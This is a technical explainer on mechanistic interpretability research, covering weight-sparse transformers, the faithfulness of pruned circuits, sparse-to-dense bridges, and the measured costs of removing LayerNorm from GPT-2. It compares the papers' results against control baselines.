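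Dense models of similar capability also failed on the long lists. Studying a sparse model therefore led to a useful finding about how dense models behave, but a dense model could make the same mistake for a different reason.

### Smaller circuits at a high price

Gao and colleagues searched for circuits in a sparse model and a dense model with about the same pretraining loss. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. When the team froze only the nodes in a circuit, performance collapsed, so the model needs those nodes for the task.

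Some of the 16-fold difference comes from how the team counts edges. If 10 entries of the residual stream feed 10 neurons, a dense model has 100 edges between them, whereas in a sparse model most of those weights are zero. The search removes nodes but not individual edges, so it keeps unimportant weights between nodes that matter. A search over edges might find smaller circuits in dense models too.

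Making a model sparser without making it larger shrinks the circuits but raises the pretraining loss. Making it wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, because each neuron then has fewer connections and training has more possible positions for the nonzero weights. However, Gao and colleagues say it remains difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the model interpretable. Training for longer also lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

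Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. GPUs get most of their speed from units that multiply dense blocks of numbers. On an H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. They can't skip zeros when the nonzero weights are scattered. The rest of the chip can, but this is faster only when fewer than about 1 per cent of the weights are nonzero, and the team's training method isn't yet suited to it. The team expects better software to narrow the gap but not to close it.

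### Circuits that pruning can invent

A small circuit that performs a task may not be the one the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits. The difference was clear on two tasks but slight on a third, where only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one.

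Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task. After a clause such as "when Rita went home", the circuit had to predict "when" for a woman's name and "is" for a man's. A circuit of about 30 nodes was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The sensible version of the task, predicting "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes. The model would not have learned the nonsense rule in training, so the search must have created the behaviour by switching off parts of the model.

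Another test used sentences with two names, where the right pronoun matches the gender of the first name. During the search, the names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name or by picking the opposite of the second. When both names have the same gender, only matching the first name works. The full model was right on 81 per cent of these same-gender sentences, but many of the 77 successful searches produced circuits that were almost always wrong on them.

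Normalisation is part of the reason the circuits are so small. Switching off most of a model reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalisation layer divides by a smaller number and each remaining node has a larger effect. A few nodes can then do what took many in the full model. When Drori fixed the divisors at their original values, the circuits became much larger. A model without LayerNorm doesn't have this problem, which is a reason to remove LayerNorm even when the aim is sparse circuits.

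Drori's searches set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used average values, so the results don't carry over directly. Drori suspects that using averages gives more faithful circuits, but the circuits found that way needed about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. As Drori points out, the fault lies with the search and is weak evidence about weight-sparse training itself. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other text.

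### Translating between a sparse and a dense model

Like an explanation of Steerling-8B, the string-closing circuit is only a hypothesis about any other model. Gao and colleagues report one sign of similarity in outputs. Sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random seeds. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) instead compares the circuits inside dense and weight-sparse models trained on the same short logical proofs. It finds little overlap between the circuits' connections, sometimes hardly more than chance.

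Bridges link the sparse model during training to the dense model, which is already trained and stays fixed. The two models have the same number of layers, with a bridge before each attention layer and each MLP. Each bridge has an encoder $f_i$, which maps the dense model's residual stream to the sparse model's, and a decoder $g_i$, which maps back. The decoder is linear. The encoder applies a linear map and then keeps only the largest values, so a bridge is much like an SAE whose features are the entries of the sparse model's residual stream.

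Three further losses join the usual cross-entropy. One asks the bridges to translate accurately:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{NMSE}}=\sum_i \mathrm{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^{d}),\,h_i^{s}\big)+\mathrm{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^{s}),\,h_i^{d}\big)$$

Here $h_i^d$ and $h_i^s$ are the dense and sparse residual streams at bridge $i$, and NMSE is a squared error scaled to the size of the activations. As in Karvonen's SAE training, squared error alone isn't enough, so the other two losses test the translation by using it:

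$$\mathcal L_{d\to s}=\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^{d},\,S_i(f_i(h_i^{d}))\big),\qquad \mathcal L_{s\to d}=\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^{d},\,D_i(g_i(h_i^{s}))\big)$$

$S_i$ and $D_i$ are the parts of the sparse and dense models from bridge $i$ onwards, and $y^d$ is the dense model's own output. At the third bridge, for example, the dense model runs its first block, the encoder translates the result, and the sparse model runs the remaining layers. The resulting prediction should match $y^d$. In the other loss, the sparse model runs first and the dense model runs the remaining layers.

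A four-layer model has eight of these bridges, so there are $2^8=256$ ways of mixing sparse and dense layers. The losses cover only the mixtures with a single switch, eight in each direction. Calculating all of these losses still adds the equivalent of 4.5 passes through each model per batch, and would add 12.5 for a model as deep as GPT-2 Small. The two models also need the same tokeniser, since the losses compare them position by position and token by token.

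Bridges tie the two models more closely than the distillation term in sparse-attention training does, because that term compares only the final predictions. With bridges, either model must be able to take over from the other at every stage. Between two bridges, the models can still compute differently. For example, a dense MLP might use 500 neurons to determine the type of a quotation mark, while its sparse counterpart uses two. This freedom makes the companion readable, but an explanation of its two neurons would not explain how the dense model's 500 work.

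### Steering the dense model through the sparse one

Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by changing one channel in the sparse model and carrying the change over to the dense one. They measured the channel on two prompts that differed in one respect, such as the type of quotation mark, and took the difference at every token. After adjusting for the models' different scales, they multiplied this difference by the bridge's weights for that channel. They then scaled the result by a steering strength between 0 and 1 and added it to the dense model's activations.

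Suppose the channel's value is 3 after a double quotation mark and −3 after a single one, and the bridge's weights for it are $(0.5,\,0,\,-0.2)$. Switching from double to single changes the channel by −6, so the dense activation changes by $(-3,\,0,\,1.2)$ at full strength and by $(-1.5,\,0,\,0.6)$ at half strength.

One experiment used the string-closing task. The sparse model's circuit resembled the one described above, and the team picked a channel at the input of the last attention layer that recorded the type of quotation mark. They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark and steered the model towards a single one. The probability that it would close the string with a single mark rose steeply.

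The other experiment used a second sparse companion of the same dense model. In Python, a colon follows `while True`, but a new line follows `return True`. The team found a channel at the input of the last MLP that was strongly negative throughout lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which end in a colon. They took code ending in `return True` and steered the channel towards its value for `while True`. The dense model became more likely to produce a colon, but the effect was less steep. Gao and colleagues describe the result as consistent with "partially editing" what the dense model represents about the line.

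Both results are causal, so they provide more than a correlation between two sets of activations would. The sparse model helped locate a direction in the dense model that its later layers use to choose a quotation mark. Some of this success was expected, because the bridges were trained to produce activations from which the dense model predicts correctly. Translating the sparse model's whole state for a single-quoted string should therefore yield a single quotation mark. The new finding is that one channel carries much of the difference. In the colon task, other channels may carry the rest, or the bridge may lose part of the signal.

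Neither experiment examined how the dense model determines the type of quotation mark or how many attention heads it uses to close strings. The experiments steered the dense model just before the last attention layer or the last MLP, when most of the computation was already done. A researcher could get a steering direction without a companion model by subtracting the dense model's activations on one prompt from its activations on the other. Comparing the two directions would show how much the sparse model contributes.

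The team chose both channels by hand because they looked important and meaningful, and didn't report how often such choices fail. The experiments cover two of the 20 tasks and one four-layer dense model. The team also didn't report how closely the mixed passes match the dense model's output, which a user would need to know before trusting a bridge on anything else. Applying the method to GPT-2 would mean training a sparse companion on far more varied text, with the extra compute that weight sparsity requires.

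### What the released files contain

OpenAI published the sparse models, the circuits and code for running and viewing them. A separate page, OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, offers one model in a form that loads through standard software, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. That is the easiest one to download, but it has no link to a dense model. The bridged models are in the main release:

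| Model | Use | Linked dense model | Encoders and decoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| csp_yolo1 | String-closing circuit | None | None |
| csp_yolo2 | Bracket and variable-type circuits | None | None |
| csp_bridge1 | Bridge results in the paper | Not named | Not mentioned |
| csp_bridge2 | "Another bridge model" | Not named | Not mentioned |
| ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625 | No evaluation reported | ss_d128_f1 | Separate file |

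OpenAI lists a configuration file and a weights file for each model, but doesn't state whether a bridged model's weights include its encoders and decoders, without which it is just another sparse model. The release also contains three dense models, but its instructions don't identify which one the bridges connect to, and the exact training settings are still marked "todo". According to the instructions, the paper's results come from csp_bridge1, but the paper describes two sparse companions, so csp_bridge2 may be the one from the colon experiment. Anyone who wants to repeat the steering should settle these points first.

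The last model in the table is *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625*, from the Hugging Face user asher577. It has two layers, keeps 1 weight in 64, and was trained on 3 billion tokens of simple stories. It is a better template for a release because asher577 names the dense model and puts the bridges in a separate file. The release includes no measurements, though, so readers can't tell from it whether the bridges work. Drori's code also trains bridges, which OpenAI's published code doesn't, but Drori's post reports results only for circuits. Published replications have therefore tested the pruning much more than the link to a dense model.

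### Reducing the cost

Gao and colleagues suggest training a companion only on a narrow set of texts that matter for safety, such as ones involving deception or refusal. The companion would have much less to learn, but it couldn't be used to explain the dense model's behaviour on other texts. The team hasn't reported trying this. In a post with the same title as the paper, they put more emphasis on training a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, and studying it for its own sake, which requires no bridges.

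Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, object that training sparse models takes substantial extra computation and may reduce fidelity. They decompose the dense model's own weights instead. Their *Sparse Weight Decomposition Checkpoints* include versions for GPT-2 Small, and the loading example replaces a single matrix in layer 8 with the product of a "read" matrix and a "write" matrix. A user can inspect the components between the two, or multiply the matrices together and run GPT-2 as usual. The rest of the network is unchanged, so users don't have to translate between two models, and they can measure how the replaced matrix affects the loss.

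## Testing whether the modified model is easier to analyse

A modification can work as its designers intended without making the model easier to analyse. SoLU, an activation function from 2022, made more MLP neurons respond to a single concept, as intended. But according to Barez and colleagues, the neurons it suppressed still carried many concepts at low strength, and the LayerNorm that followed could amplify these weak signals again, so the mixture of concepts remained available to later layers.

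Anyone who publishes a checkpoint as easier to study has to measure the gain with the method the change was meant to help. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* tests two such methods, direct logit attribution and attribution patching, on GPT-2 without LayerNorm.

### Direct logit attribution

The direct effect of a component, such as an attention head, is the part of its influence on a logit that doesn't pass through any later layer. To compute it, subtract the component's output $c$ from the final residual stream $r$ and see how the logits change:

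$$\mathrm{DE}(c)=\big[\mathrm{LN}(r)-\mathrm{LN}(r-c)\big]\,W_U$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. Direct logit attribution estimates this by freezing the final LayerNorm's divisor at $\sigma_r$, its value for the full stream. If the vectors are already centred and $\gamma$ is folded into $W_U$, the estimate and its error are

$$\mathrm{DLA}(c)=\frac{c}{\sigma_r}\,W_U,\qquad \mathrm{DE}(c)-\mathrm{DLA}(c)=(r-c)\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma_r}-\frac{1}{\sigma_{r-c}}\Big)W_U$$

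The error arises because removing the component changes how LayerNorm scales everything else in the stream. In the earlier three-entry example, an attention head wrote $(2,-1,-1)$, an MLP wrote $(0,3,-3)$, and the first entry after normalisation was the logit for "Paris". The table gives each component's contribution to that logit, with LayerNorm and with a FakeLN that always divides by 2.12.

| | Attribution, with LayerNorm | Direct effect, with LayerNorm | Either one, without LayerNorm |
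|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| MLP | 0 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.71 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Actual logit | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

The MLP gets no share because it wrote nothing to the first entry, but removing it doubles the logit, so its direct effect is −0.71.

An analyst can also get the exact direct effects in the original GPT-2 by recomputing the final LayerNorm once for each component. This takes little compute, but unlike the attributions, the effects don't add up to the logit. Without LayerNorm, a single number gives both a component's share of the logit and the direct effect of removing it.

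To see how large the error is in practice, Baroni and colleagues computed both quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 Small. They used 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens and looked at the logit of the correct next token. Their measure divides the average error by the average size of the direct effect:

$$\mathrm{NMAE}=\frac{\sum_i|\mathrm{DLA}_i-\mathrm{DE}_i|}{\sum_i|\mathrm{DE}_i|}\times100\%$$

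| Model | Error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Small | 49.07% | 29.92–66.10% |
| Matched control | 57.85% | 38.52–74.52% |
| Without LayerNorm | 0.00% | 0.00–0.00% |

The modified model's zero error follows from the algebra, so measuring it mainly confirms that the removal was complete. The figure for the original model is more informative, because researchers had been using the approximation without knowing how far off it was on average. An error of half the true effect is possible even when one head barely changes $\sigma$, because the change acts on the whole stream. If the rest of the stream contributes 10 to a logit and a head changes the divisor by 1 per cent, the logit shifts by about 0.1, which is half the head's own contribution if that contribution is 0.2.

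Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the improvement, since the control's error was no smaller than the original's. It may have been larger, but the intervals overlap too much to tell.

The test measures one token's logit rather than the difference between two tokens' logits. Some of the error may therefore be a shift shared by many logits, which matters less for the prediction. Exact attribution also covers only direct effects, so a head that acts mainly through later layers will be assigned a small share of the logit with or without LayerNorm.

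### Attribution patching

Activation patching measures indirect effects as well. With an activation from a "clean" prompt, which the model answers correctly, inserted into a run on a "corrupted" one, the change in a score $f$, such as the gap between two logits, is

$$\Delta=f\big(x_{\text{corr}};\,a\leftarrow a_{\text{clean}}\big)-f(x_{\text{corr}})$$

Each activation needs its own run. Testing the residual stream before all 12 blocks of GPT-2 Small, at each position of a 15-token prompt, takes 180 runs. Attribution patching replaces them with two forward passes and one backward pass. It measures how steeply the score changes around the corrupted activation, then assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to the clean one:

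$$\Delta_{\text{attr}}=\nabla_a f(x_{\text{corr}})\cdot(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corr}})$$

There was good reason to think LayerNorm caused attribution patching's errors. Neel Nanda described the problem in 2023 and called LayerNorm "a particularly thorny nonlinearity". Suppose the corrupted prompt gives a two-entry stream of $(2,-2)$ and the clean prompt gives $(-2,2)$. LayerNorm turns these into $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, so patching changes the first entry of the output by −2. A small step from $(2,-2)$ towards $(-2,2)$ only shortens the vector, so LayerNorm's output stays the same. The slope is therefore zero, and attribution patching predicts no effect. With a FakeLN that always divides by 2, the estimate is −2, which is correct.

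Baroni and colleagues tested the idea on 480 prompts for indirect object identification, the task of supplying the recipient's name. They varied the names, places and objects, and paired each prompt with others that covered every order of the names. They patched the residual stream before each block, where attribution patching is known to do badly in models with LayerNorm. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over all token positions in each model, then subtracted the LayerNorm-free model's total from the matched control's. A positive result would mean that removing LayerNorm had helped.

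The average over the 12 layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. This is slightly worse than no change, but only about one standard error from zero. The original model gave very similar results to the other two.

Baroni and colleagues conclude that the errors probably come from the transformer's other nonlinearities. Attention's softmax and the MLP's activation function can cause the same kind of error as LayerNorm in the two-entry example. If the corrupted prompt leaves an MLP neuron firmly off, the activation function's slope is close to zero, so attribution patching predicts almost no effect even when the clean activation would switch the neuron on.

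The result doesn't establish that LayerNorm's own contribution was small. Fine-tuning changed all the weights, so removing LayerNorm could have eliminated one source of error while making the softmax or the MLPs harder to approximate. Researchers could separate these explanations by computing the estimate with the true attention patterns inserted and measuring how much of the error disappears in each model. The test also covers only the residual stream, on one task, in the smallest GPT-2. Building sparse circuits automatically might also benefit from removing LayerNorm, but Baroni and colleagues left that for future work.

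### Counting the parts of a circuit

The usual evidence that a sparse model is analysable is a small circuit. Part of any reduction in circuit size follows automatically from sparsity, as with the sparse-attention models, because closed links and zero weights can't be part of a circuit.

The comparison also depends on how well researchers have searched the dense model for circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits in ordinary language models are already sparse when counted in individual neurons.

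Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy" for interpretability. For example, in their hand-analysed circuit for counting brackets, the six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. To simplify the description, they left out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, which have another 1,217 connections. They think this circuit would be hard to trace without already knowing the task.

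The other circuit records whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the token that gives its type, and a later head uses the name to find that token and retrieve the type. The seven channels involved have 100 connections in total. Gao and colleagues describe the result as only partly interpretable. They found that in more complex tasks, a concept is often spread over several nodes that also do other things.

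A sparser model can be easier to analyse by one reasonable measure and harder by another. To explain a node fully, an analyst has to explain how strongly it activates as well as when. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced every node in a circuit with a switch that could take only two values, and measured how much worse the circuit did its task. With the total number of parameters fixed, less sparse models, which have more nonzero weights, generally had circuits that were larger but easier to convert to switches. The results were noisy, and being convertible isn't the same as being understandable. One bracket-counting node, for example, is understandable but has three meaningful values, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list.

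### What mean ablation leaves untested

Counting a circuit's parts is useful only if the circuit does the work. The common test is mean ablation, which fixes every node outside the circuit at its average value. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* gives the standard score, called faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is performance on the task, $C$ is the circuit, $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node ablated. If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3.6 and the fully ablated model 0, faithfulness is 0.9. The test for completeness instead ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the model. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

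A circuit can pass the faithfulness test but fail the completeness test. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports both measures for 16 short story prompts, with 20 neurons in each circuit. It defines completeness as the fraction of the correct token's probability that survives when the circuit is ablated. Faithfulness was at least 0.95 for 14 of the circuits, but ablation reduced the probability to a fifth or less for only 11. For some prompts, including ones ending in "mirror" and "read", much of the probability survived, so the model had other routes to the same word that an explanation based on the small circuit alone would leave out.

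Passing both tests doesn't show that the excluded nodes are irrelevant. Suppose one neuron outside the circuit raises a logit by 3 on some texts and lowers it by 3 on others, while a second neuron always cancels the change. Mean ablation sets both effects to zero, and the circuit works perfectly. But if the analyst gives each neuron a value from a different text, their effects may no longer cancel, and the logit can move by 6. The model's prediction therefore depends on the two neurons cancelling, but the circuit diagram omits them.

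Causal scrubbing makes this stricter substitution and also requires that any two values described as meaning the same thing be interchangeable. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found that the substitution alone was a much harder test to pass than mean ablation. Their circuits meet the interchangeability requirement on some tasks but not others.

Gao and colleagues argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, because unusual activations should damage performance far more often than they improve it. Drori's nonsense circuits are evidence against relying on this argument, though he set deleted nodes to zero instead of their averages. Gao and colleagues' stronger argument is that activation patching doesn't detect information that both prompts share. In one version of the variable-type task, each pair of prompts uses the same variable name, so patching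 misses the heads that copy the name. Mean ablation removes that information and reveals the model's dependence on it.

After each search, Gao and colleagues also adjust the pruned circuit's logits with a fitted scale and shift that are not part of the model, because pruning often leaves the logits badly calibrated. They say it is unclear whether this step is principled.

### Explaining single weights

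A circuit explains what some weights do for one task, but the same weights may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) try to describe when individual weights matter across the whole range of training text.

Their procedure has three steps:

1. Set the weight to zero, run the model on a body of text, and find the positions where the predictions change most.
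2. Show those passages to a language model (Gemini 3 Flash in the main experiments), which writes 100 short Python functions. Each is a guess at the rule, such as "the current token is a digit".
3. Score every function by removing the weight everywhere except where the function is true, then everywhere except where it is false.

Write $\mathrm{CE}_0$ for the model's normal loss, $\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing$ for the loss without the weight, and $\mathrm{CE}_f$ for the loss when the weight is active only where function $f$ is true. Then

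$$\text{recovery}(f)=1-\frac{\mathrm{CE}_f-\mathrm{CE}_0}{\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing-\mathrm{CE}_0},\qquad \text{score}(f)=\min\big(\text{recovery}(f),\,1-\text{recovery}(\text{not }f)\big)$$

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only where the function is true leaves an increase of 0.0001, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only where the function is false leaves an increase of 0.0008, so recovery is 0.2. The score is the smaller of the first recovery and one minus the second, which here is 0.8. A function counts as an explanation if it scores at least 0.75 and is true at no more than half of all positions. Without the limit on positions, a function that was always true would get a perfect score. A function that is true at random half the time scores about 0.5.

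One weight in Gao and colleagues' Python model passed with 100 per cent recovery. It matters almost only at the words `import` and `from`.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled nonzero weights from the MLPs of four models. They tested each explanation on the text it came from, on one new text, and on ten more. The last column of the table counts a weight only if its average score over those ten was high enough and reliably above chance.

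| Model | Same text | One new text | Ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 per cent for the sparse models, which doesn't match any of these columns.

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. On the text that produced the explanations, the sparse model's rate was 1.6 times the dense model's. On ten new texts, the sparse model's rate was more than six times as high, so a test without fresh text would have understated the gain. The Python model and Pythia-70m differ in too many other ways for the gap between them to measure the effect of sparsity. For example, code has many fixed keywords, which a short function can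 list.

Effect sizes may explain part of the difference. A dense model spreads its computation over many weights, so removing one often changes the loss by little more than measurement noise, and explanations of such a weight can't be scored reliably. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that the sparse models still did better among weights with similar effects, but few weights in the dense models had large effects, and none in the Pythia sample did.

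Even in the best model, 85 per cent of the sampled weights had no reliable explanation. The paper concludes that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models can be explained, but only because it counts the zeros, which make up about 99 per cent of the Python model and need no explanation. A model could score higher on that measure just by having more zeros.

Switching the explainer to another language model also changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The results depend on which functions are permitted, too. For one weight that helps the Python model avoid closing a string too early, functions limited to the current token scored no better than −0.98, but letting them look back eight tokens raised the score to 0.83. Some of the unexplained weights may therefore have simple roles that the permitted functions can't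 express.

This kind of explanation covers when a weight matters, not what it computes, but it can still add detail to a coarser description. For example, one neuron in the Python model seems to detect numbers, but its nine input weights respond to different cases, such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

### A test plan

A team that claims its checkpoint is easier to analyse can test the claim in four steps:

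1. Name the method that should improve and the measurement that will check it. For an estimate such as direct logit attribution, compare the estimated effects with the measured ones. For a circuit, ablate the circuit and then everything outside it, and do the same with random components in equal numbers, as Barez and colleagues recommend. In *Sparse Transformer*, removing 11 random neurons left the example word's probability almost unchanged.
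2. Choose the tasks, thresholds and model versions before seeing the results. Gao and colleagues' three hand-analysed circuits, chosen for their apparent simplicity, can't represent all 20 tasks. Sheng and Fu decided in advance to draw their circuit comparisons from models with 75 per cent of the weights set to zero, and repeated others at five levels of sparsity with three random seeds.
3. Run the same analysis, with the same effort, on the matched control. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) scores explanations of an image model by adding pixels to a blank image, most important first, and tracking the model's confidence. The original scored 0.599 and a version with 10 per cent of its weights pruned scored 0.702, but a control fine-tuned without pruning scored 0.708. Fine-tuning had also made the models more confident. After dividing by confidence, the scores were 0.770, 0.783 and 0.790.
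4. Report the failures along with the successes, including tasks that showed no gain, searches that found no circuit and weights that nobody could explain. Baroni and colleagues put the null result for attribution patching in their abstract, so anyone who wants a better model for that method can find out before downloading theirs.

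## Measuring the loss in output fidelity

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 XL raises the loss by about 0.03 nats per token. Other results in the paper range from a decrease of 0.05 nats to an increase of 128. These figures all describe the same checkpoint, but they differ because the paper compares it with two baselines on three sets of text, and because a few tokens can strongly affect a mean.

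### Against the original or against the control

The table gives mean losses for each original model, its matched control and its version without LayerNorm on the filtered Pile, a large open collection of varied text. Baroni and colleagues filtered it by dropping every sequence containing tokens they had found in the Pile but not in OpenWebText.

| Model | Original | Control | Without LayerNorm | Cost against original | Cost against control |
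|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.7899 | 2.8112 | 2.8757 | 0.0858 | 0.0645 |
| Medium | 2.5390 | 2.5724 | 2.6352 | 0.0962 | 0.0628 |
| Large | 2.4347 | 2.5074 | 2.5159 | 0.0812 | 0.0085 |
| XL | 2.3739 | 2.3821 | 2.3992 | 0.0253 | 0.0171 |

For GPT-2 Large, the cost is 0.0812 nats against the original and 0.0085 against the control. Someone deciding whether to work with the modified model instead of the original needs the larger figure, because it measures everything that changed between the two. Someone asking what LayerNorm contributes needs the smaller one, because both models went through 600 steps of fine-tuning and only one lost its LayerNorms. The difference between the two figures is the effect of fine-tuning:

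$$\underbrace{L_{\text{modified}}-L_{\text{original}}}_{0.0812}=\underbrace{L_{\text{modified}}-L_{\text{control}}}_{0.0085}+\underbrace{L_{\text{control}}-L_{\text{original}}}_{0.0727}$$

About 90 per cent of GPT-2 Large's extra loss therefore came from fine-tuning. In the other three sizes, removing LayerNorm accounted for 65 to 75 per cent of the extra loss.

Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, gives a better sense of scale. A model with a perplexity of 12 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 12 equally likely tokens. A difference between two losses becomes a ratio between two perplexities:

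$$\frac{e^{2.5159}}{e^{2.4347}}=e^{0.0812}\approx1.085$$

GPT-2 Large's perplexity rises from 11.4 to 12.4, an increase of 8.5 per cent. Compared with the control, its perplexity is higher by a factor of $e^{0.0085}$, or less than 1 per cent.

The 0.0085 figure for GPT-2 Large depends on a single control run. That control's loss rose by 0.0727 nats, more than twice as much as the control for any other size. If it had risen by only 0.0082, as XL's did, the increase attributed to removing LayerNorm from Large would have been 0.073. The low figure may therefore reflect a poor control run more than a small effect from removing LayerNorm. A second control run with the data in a different order would help to settle this. Because the controls trained without the auxiliary loss, the last column measures the effect of the whole removal procedure.

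A smaller test of GPT-2 XL shows how much the sample of text matters. On 1,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens from the filtered Pile, the losses were 2.542 for the original, 2.540 for the control and 2.568 for the model without LayerNorm. The gap between the model without LayerNorm and the original is almost the same as before, at 0.026 nats, but its gap to the control rises from 0.017 to 0.028 nats because the control is now slightly better than the original instead of slightly worse.

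Baroni and colleagues give each of these losses a 95 per cent confidence interval of about ±0.008. An interval for the difference in loss between two models would be more useful. Hard passages are hard for every version of GPT-2, so subtracting the losses token by token removes most of the variation between texts. Neither kind of interval includes the variation between training runs, which can be measured only by repeating the training.

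### How closely the control has to match

Heimersheim trained three controls for his 2024 version of GPT-2 Small, so we can see what happens when a control doesn't match. Version 4, his best model without LayerNorm, had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText and 2.900 on the Pile. The table gives its apparent increase in loss relative to each control.

| Control | Loss on OpenWebText | Loss on the Pile | Cost on OpenWebText | Cost on the Pile |
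|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps, constant learning rate | 2.989 | 2.880 | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| 2,000 steps, constant learning rate | 2.978 | 2.905 | 0.022 | −0.005 |
| 1,200 steps, warmup and decay | 2.966 | 2.850 | 0.034 | 0.050 |

Only the last control had the same training schedule. Compared with the 2,000-step control, removing LayerNorm would appear to improve predictions on the Pile. The constant learning rate seems to have worsened that control's predictions on text outside its training data, and longer training worsened them further.

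Benchmark scores depend on the baseline in the same way. Heimersheim also tested the models on HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most sensible ending for a passage. Version 4 scored 29.51 per cent, half a point below its matched control but only 0.05 points below the original. The three controls ranged from 29.64 to 30.01, so half a point is not much larger than the differences between ordinary fine-tuning runs. Guessing among the four endings would score 25 per cent, and GPT-2 Small scores only a few points higher, so the test can't detect much damage.

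Comparing losses from different papers requires even more caution. The original GPT-2 Small has a loss of 3.095 on OpenWebText and 2.856 on the Pile in the 2024 paper, but 3.1006 and 2.8450 in the later one. The model is identical, so the differences must come from the evaluation. They are about as large as the 0.0085 for GPT-2 Large. A fair comparison of the 2024 checkpoint with the later one would run both on the same text.

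### Why OpenWebText is misleading

On OpenWebText, the modified models appear to be better than the originals.

| Model | Original | Control | Without LayerNorm | Cost against original | Cost against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.1006 | 3.0126 | 3.0797 | −0.0209 | 0.0671 |
| Medium | 2.8145 | 2.7390 | 2.7642 | −0.0503 | 0.0252 |
| Large | 2.6623 | 2.6240 | 2.6384 | −0.0239 | 0.0144 |
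| XL | 2.5567 | 2.4799 | 2.5052 | −0.0515 | 0.0253 |

Without LayerNorm, GPT-2 Small has a validation loss of 3.0797, compared with 3.1006 for the original. But the model without LayerNorm was fine-tuned on OpenWebText, while OpenAI trained the original on a similar set of web pages that it didn't release. The validation documents were not in the fine-tuning set, but they have the same mixture of sites and the same formatting, which favours a model fine-tuned on that collection. The control, which was fine-tuned on the same collection but kept LayerNorm, had a loss 0.088 nats lower than the original's. Removing LayerNorm raised the loss by 0.067 nats relative to the control.

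The order of the three models changes with the text. At every size, the original does worst on OpenWebText and best on the filtered Pile. The model without LayerNorm comes second on OpenWebText and last on the filtered Pile. The control does better than it on both, so the order of those two doesn't depend on which models had seen OpenWebText.

Baroni and colleagues measure the modified model's loss in fidelity on each dataset against whichever model did best there. The baseline is therefore the control on OpenWebText and the original model on the filtered Pile. For GPT-2 XL, both differences are 0.0253, so the 0.03 in the abstract could refer to either. For GPT-2 Large, the difference is 0.0144 on one dataset and 0.0812 on the other, and most of that gap comes from the change of baseline.

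Testing on text unlike the training data can also show whether removing LayerNorm makes a model generalise worse. Heimersheim found that removal raised loss more on the Pile than on OpenWebText (0.050 against 0.034 nats), which might indicate worse generalisation. But it also brought the model's losses on the two datasets closer together, so he drew no conclusion. Results from the later models are also inconclusive. Relative to their controls, the increase in loss is much larger on the filtered Pile for Medium, but slightly smaller for the other three sizes.

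The same reasoning applies to the sparse-attention models, which were trained towards a target loss. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025), another version of the sparse-attention paper, compared the sparse GPT-2 Small only with the untouched source model and found that the sparse model's loss was about 0.02 nats higher. If a dense control had improved by just the 0.088 nats that GPT-2 Small's control improved after 300 steps on OpenWebText, sparsity would have raised the loss by about 0.11 nats, more than five times the apparent figure. This estimate is rough because the sparse model works with sequences of 64 tokens.

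The problem is probably smaller for OLMo-7B, because Draye and colleagues fine-tuned it on Dolma, its original training dataset. For Llama, they did train a dense control, but they describe the two losses only as comparable, so readers can't calculate the difference.

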